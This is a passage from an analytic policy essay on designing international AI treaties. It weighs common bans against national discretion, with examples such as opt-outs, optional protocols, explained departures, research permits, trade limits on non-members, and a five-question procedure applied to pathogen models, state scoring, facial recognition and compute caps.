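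This theory explains compliance better in countries with independent courts. The Soviet Union spent years arguing about arms-control rules while it broke the ban on biological weapons. The process the theory describes is also slow, and AI developers may not leave governments enough time for it. Still, the theory counters the claim that treaties between rivals are worthless unless someone can punish every breach.

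Lewis's last condition conflicts with the case for wider representation. He argues that each additional participant makes agreement harder and that the United Nations is the wrong place to begin. But when fewer countries write a ban, the others have less reason to regard it as theirs. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by submitting identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a larger conference. Countries without nuclear weapons then won several changes, including a promise of negotiations on disarmament, but failed to remove the distinction between countries that could keep nuclear weapons and the rest.

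## Ways to combine common bans with national choice

A treaty can ban pathogen models for every party and leave facial recognition to each government. It can also ban something everywhere but let a country make an exception under certain conditions. These mixed designs differ in which rules all parties share, who may depart from them and how they tend to fail.

### Letting countries add or decline bans

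Under a common minimum, a party may add to the shared list of bans but not subtract from it. Article 22 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) could be the model for the clause on additions. The list is harder to get right. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, repeats a 1981 warning that treaties tend to reflect the preferences of the "most intransigent or risk-averse nations". If every government must accept every item, the list may shrink to what even the most reluctant of them would have banned anyway.

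Under a framework treaty with optional protocols, all parties share general duties, and each ban is in a separate protocol that a country can join or decline. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention works this way. In 2012 its members adopted a protocol on illegal trade, but it took effect only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. Six years is too long for a limit on AI training, because more efficient training methods would have made the limit obsolete by then.

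The countries that matter most may also decline the protocol. Negotiators can specify that it takes effect only once named countries have ratified it, so that no country gives up an activity while a rival continues it. But this gives each named country a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never entered into force because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it.

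Under a treaty that allows reservations or opt-outs, a ban binds every party that does not exempt itself. An opt-out clause lets a country reject a ban that the parties adopt after it has joined. When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Norway used its right to object, and its whalers still hunt legally. The usual problem with opt-outs is that the countries that most want to continue an activity exempt themselves.

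Countries have the same legal choice whether they may opt out of a ban or opt into one, but the default may matter a great deal in practice. In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) draws on behavioural economics to argue that how such options are framed strongly affects what states choose. If so, a treaty with ten bans and a right to opt out would probably bind more countries than ten optional protocols with the same wording.

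### Controlling the exceptions

Under a default ban with published reasons, any party can lift the ban at home, but only after explaining why. The EU already bans police facial recognition by default and lets national laws lift the ban. A treaty could add a duty to justify each exception to the other parties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a similar rule for emergencies, under which a government that suspends some of the Covenant's rights must tell the other parties which ones and why.

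Duties to give reasons are less common when a country leaves a treaty altogether. Helfer reports that the large majority of exit clauses do not require a reason. Even when a treaty requires one, governments may disagree about whether it is good enough. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. A duty to explain an AI exception would achieve little if a government could meet it with two lines about public safety, so the treaty would have to specify what evidence the government must publish.

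With common definitions and national licensing, governments agree on what counts as dangerous and how to test for it, and each country's regulator decides which of its own companies may go ahead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would develop standards and monitor compliance, either within the UN or independently. If it checked the regulators rather than every developer, it could be fairly small.

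The obvious risk is that AI companies could register in countries with lenient regulators, as shipowners have long done with their vessels. Common standards also take time to write. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI may require faster action than this process usually allows, and that a broad membership may slow it further.

A supervised research permit exempts an approved project from a research ban. A laboratory might get one to test whether attackers could defeat a model's safeguards against helping with pathogens. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's convention calls on parties to enable controlled environments for testing AI, as appropriate, under the supervision of their own authorities. The draft agreement on superintelligence would instead allow some activities only under international supervision.

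Governments can abuse permits they issue themselves, as happened with whaling. The whaling convention lets each government license its own nationals to kill whales for research. Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales under one such programme from 2005, and the meat went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme's permits were not for purposes of scientific research. International supervisors would make such abuse harder, but companies and armies would have to show them secret work.

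### Limiting trade with outsiders

Parties can also agree to restrict trade with countries that stay out, as they did in the ozone treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that countries might refuse AI imports from places that an international body has not certified, much as they refuse flights from places not certified under aviation rules. It also suggests rewarding participants with access to AI technology or computing power. Article I of Scher and colleagues' draft goes much further, allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

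Control over access can give countries a strong penalty. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the example of oil tankers. Early rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see the tanks, and a port could impose the penalty without help from the ship's home country.

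Trade limits would work much better for AI chips, which must be physically shipped, than for models, which can be downloaded without passing through customs. They would also be expensive to use against the United States or China, because members might lose more from the restrictions than the targeted non-member would.

### One clause in three versions

Suppose a government gives every citizen a score. Unpaid taxes, traffic fines and online complaints about officials all lower it, and the housing office uses it to rank applicants for public flats. The government likes the scheme and would rather not change it. Negotiators could offer it any of these clauses:

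- Full discretion: "Each party shall assess the need to ban AI scoring of people's general conduct by public authorities, where it considers such scoring incompatible with human rights."
- Explained departure: "No public authority shall use AI to score people's general conduct. A party may permit a specific use by law for up to three years if, six months beforehand, it publishes the purpose, the safeguards and its evidence that milder measures would fail."
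- Absolute ban: "No public authority shall use AI to score people's general conduct. No party may make a reservation or exception to this article."

| | Full discretion | Explained departure | Absolute ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the scheme continue? | Yes | Yes, after a new law and published reasons | No |
| What must the government do? | Nothing, unless it considers the scheme incompatible with human rights | Publish its evidence, pass a law and repeat this every three years | Close the scheme and find another way to rank applicants |
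| What can other countries check? | Almost nothing | Whether the law and the reasons exist, and how good the reasons are | Whether the scheme still operates |
| What is the easiest way round the clause? | Never reach the conclusion | Publish weak evidence | Rename the score a "tenancy risk assessment" |

The full-discretion clause, which follows Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's convention, would leave the scheme untouched. The absolute ban would end it, but only if the government joined the treaty and lost any dispute over what "general conduct" means.

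Explained departure would probably change part of the scheme. The government could make a case for counting unpaid taxes, but it would have to explain in public why someone who complains about an official should wait longer for a flat, and it might quietly stop counting complaints instead.

The middle clause may also be easier to police than the absolute one. Schwab and colleagues argue that many absolute bans lack detection mechanisms because they are typically in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or pressure on a country's reputation. Conditional bans are mostly in regulatory systems that already have a supervisor. A government that must apply for an exception also creates a written record.

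### Five questions for sorting bans

Negotiators could choose between these designs by asking the same five questions about each proposed ban.

| Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the harm cross borders? | Countries decide jointly | Each country decides |
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | Allow explained departures | Allow no departures |
| Do governments already agree? | Put the ban in the main treaty | Put it in an optional protocol, with trade limits on outsiders |
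| Can negotiators word the ban narrowly? | Ban the activity | Agree on definitions and license it case by case |
| Can inspectors find breaches? | Inspect the activity | Regulate something they can see, like the tankers' ballast tanks |

If the harm stays at home, the other questions are for each parliament, although a group of countries can still choose to go further together. Applied to four proposed bans, the procedure gives these results:

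| Case | Crosses borders? | Reversible? | Governments agree? | Narrow wording? | Breaches detectable? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI help in designing pathogens | Yes | No | On the aim | Yes, with work | Mostly, by testing before release | A common ban on release with no opt-outs, and permits for research |
| State scoring of citizens | Rarely | Partly | Only on the words | Yes | Partly, through the people scored | National choice |
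| Live facial recognition by police | Rarely | Mostly | No | Yes | If the police keep logs | National choice |
| Training above a computing threshold | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes | For large runs | Common definitions and national licensing, with a cap in an optional protocol |

Even in the pathogen case, which has the clearest answers, people can disagree about where to apply the ban. Someone who thinks laboratory work and materials are an attacker's main obstacles would expect AI advice to add little danger, and might leave the models to national regulators and apply the common rule to companies that make synthetic DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that those companies need common rules because an unregulated supplier anywhere can become a safe haven. It concludes that the biological weapons treaty and the Security Council's Resolution 1540 already provide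 a legal basis for making suppliers screen their orders. Governments would only have to clarify this, although even that would be difficult now.

People may also doubt that testing can find a breach. Schwab and colleagues report that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test leading models before release, but only under voluntary arrangements that give them days rather than weeks. Someone who thinks that is far too short would answer no to the last question and look for the equivalent of a ballast tank. For example, a treaty could require developers to leave certain virology data out of training and let inspectors examine the data.

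State scoring is a harder case for the procedure because some people reject its opening question. The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, even though a government that tortures its own citizens may harm nobody abroad. Anyone who sees scoring as a similar violation would want an absolute ban, at least in a protocol for willing countries. That would be reasonable, but it might not change much. *What Makes International Agreements Work*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, observes that the core UN human-rights treaties are broad but appear to have little impact. The explained-departure clause may achieve more with governments that would sign an absolute ban and ignore it.

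People mainly disagree about whether the harm from live facial recognition is reversible. A city can switch off its cameras in an afternoon, but a protester imprisoned for a year after being identified cannot get that year back. If people stop protesting, the government may never face enough pressure to remove the cameras. Either way, the choice stays with each country, because the harm falls on its own residents. As with scoring, someone who wants a worldwide ban has to argue that whether the harm crosses borders is the wrong test.

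The answers matter most for the limit on training. Someone who thinks a very large model could escape human control would say that the harm crosses borders and is irreversible, so the procedure would lead to a joint cap from which no country may depart. Because governments do not agree on a cap, it would have to start as an optional protocol that limits chip sales to countries that have not joined. Someone who sees a large model as a product that its maker can withdraw would leave the whole matter to each country.

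Common definitions with national licensing would be a workable compromise. Governments would count training operations the same way and register large runs, but each would decide which runs to permit. If they later came to fear the same danger, they could add a cap without first arguing about how to measure it. Finke expects governments that believe strongly in large-scale AI risk to give less weight to sovereignty. He points out that fear of nuclear war led countries to accept nuclear inspections they might otherwise have considered too intrusive.

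### Many countries or strict duties

The more a treaty requires, the fewer countries may join it. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A good record of compliance therefore proves little about a treaty's depth. They compare such a record to that of a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

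Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without a deal. Each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even a threat to end the deal permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37%. Deeper cooperation therefore needs stronger enforcement. One way to make deeper cooperation possible is to admit only countries that will rarely want to cheat, but Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states have to choose between a large membership and strict rules.

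The best data come from environmental treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared ratifications of 211 global ones. With other features held constant, they found these differences:

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
| --- | --- |
| Specific obligations | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
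| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance open to all parties | 79% more |
| Protection of a global public good | 45% fewer |

On these figures, a treaty that would otherwise attract 100 countries would attract 70 if it had specific obligations, and 125 if it also offered assistance to all of them. This is encouraging for supporters of precise bans, and it suggests that poorer countries' requests for computing power and technical help should be taken seriously.

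The figures are uncertain, partly because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had monitoring or enforcement. They admit that many of these provisions may be largely nominal, and inspections inside a data centre would be much more intrusive than most of them. Negotiators may also have weakened some treaties to attract members. If so, the study understates how much strict duties deter countries from joining. Its predictions for individual treaties are also rough. It predicted 64 ratifications for the Kyoto climate protocol, which had 109.

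There may be no trade-off if members can set their policies at different levels. Bernauer and colleagues credit this argument to Gilligan, whose formal model produces the trade-off only when every member must adopt the same level. Gilligan (2004) also points to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which began in 1947 with 23 members. Its founders invited countries widely and excluded none for being too protectionist. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, which examines the same agreement and its successor, notes that earlier studies found little support for a trade-off.

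The argument for letting each member of an agreement set its own rules works for tariffs, because one member's high tariff does not stop the others from lowering theirs. It also works for facial recognition, but it fails for pathogen models, because a member with weak rules would put all the others at risk. The trade-off between common bans and national choice is therefore hardest to avoid for the most harmful uses of AI.

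Barrett (2002) shows that countries will often do better with a weaker treaty designed to keep everyone in ("broad but shallow") than with a stronger one that has fewer members ("narrow but deep"). In the earlier example of the hacking models, a complete ban by four of ten countries achieved 40% of the possible gain. A partial ban that all ten obeyed would achieve more if each country prevented more than 40% of its releases.

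The outcome depends on whether the ten would comply. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) finds exceptions only for trade and finance treaties and for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Since Bernauer and colleagues found no evidence that such mechanisms deter countries from joining, negotiators who need more members should probably shorten the list of bans before weakening enforcement.

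### Whether a minimum becomes a ceiling

Some supporters of strict AI rules worry that a common minimum would become the most that any country does. A minister under pressure from industry could say that the country already meets its international obligations. Trade law can also discourage stricter rules. Under World Trade Organization rules, a food-safety measure that follows an international standard is presumed lawful, while a country that wants a stricter one may have to justify it scientifically. Trade law might come to treat an AI minimum in a similar way.

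The best reply comes from tobacco control. The tobacco convention requires health warnings to cover at least 30% of a cigarette packet, but Uruguay required 80%. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought an arbitration case against Uruguay and lost in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the convention as being of "paramount importance" to Uruguay's defence. The convention thus helped a small country go well beyond the common minimum. An AI treaty could make such a defence easier by stating, as Article 22 does, that parties may adopt stricter rules. No clause can stop a minister from using the minimum as an excuse to do no more, but without a treaty that minister might have done nothing.

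### Whether opt-outs empty a ban

Opt-outs can make a treaty look much stronger than it is. Suppose ten countries sign a treaty with ten bans, and each opts out of the two that would affect its own companies or police. The treaty would still contain 80 of the 100 possible commitments, but no government would have to change anything.

Helfer replies that flexibility works like insurance. Governments accept broader and deeper commitments if they know they can adjust them when they prove more burdensome than expected. If a treaty offers no formal way to do this, they may do so informally, by interpreting an ambiguous term to suit themselves or by not complying. With an open opt-out, other countries at least know which commitments a government has opted out of. Negotiators can also make opting out harder by requiring published reasons and a new vote every few years. But clauses that are too easy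 to use invite abuse, while those that are too hard to use may prevent agreement or lead to widespread violations.

This reply is persuasive for facial recognition, where one country's exemption does little harm to other countries. It is much weaker for pathogen models, because knowing which government permits their release does not protect anyone from an epidemic. A ban on them should have no opt-outs, even if some countries then refuse to join. Closing exceptions can also drive out members. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, five years after the International Court of Justice ruled against its research permits, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.
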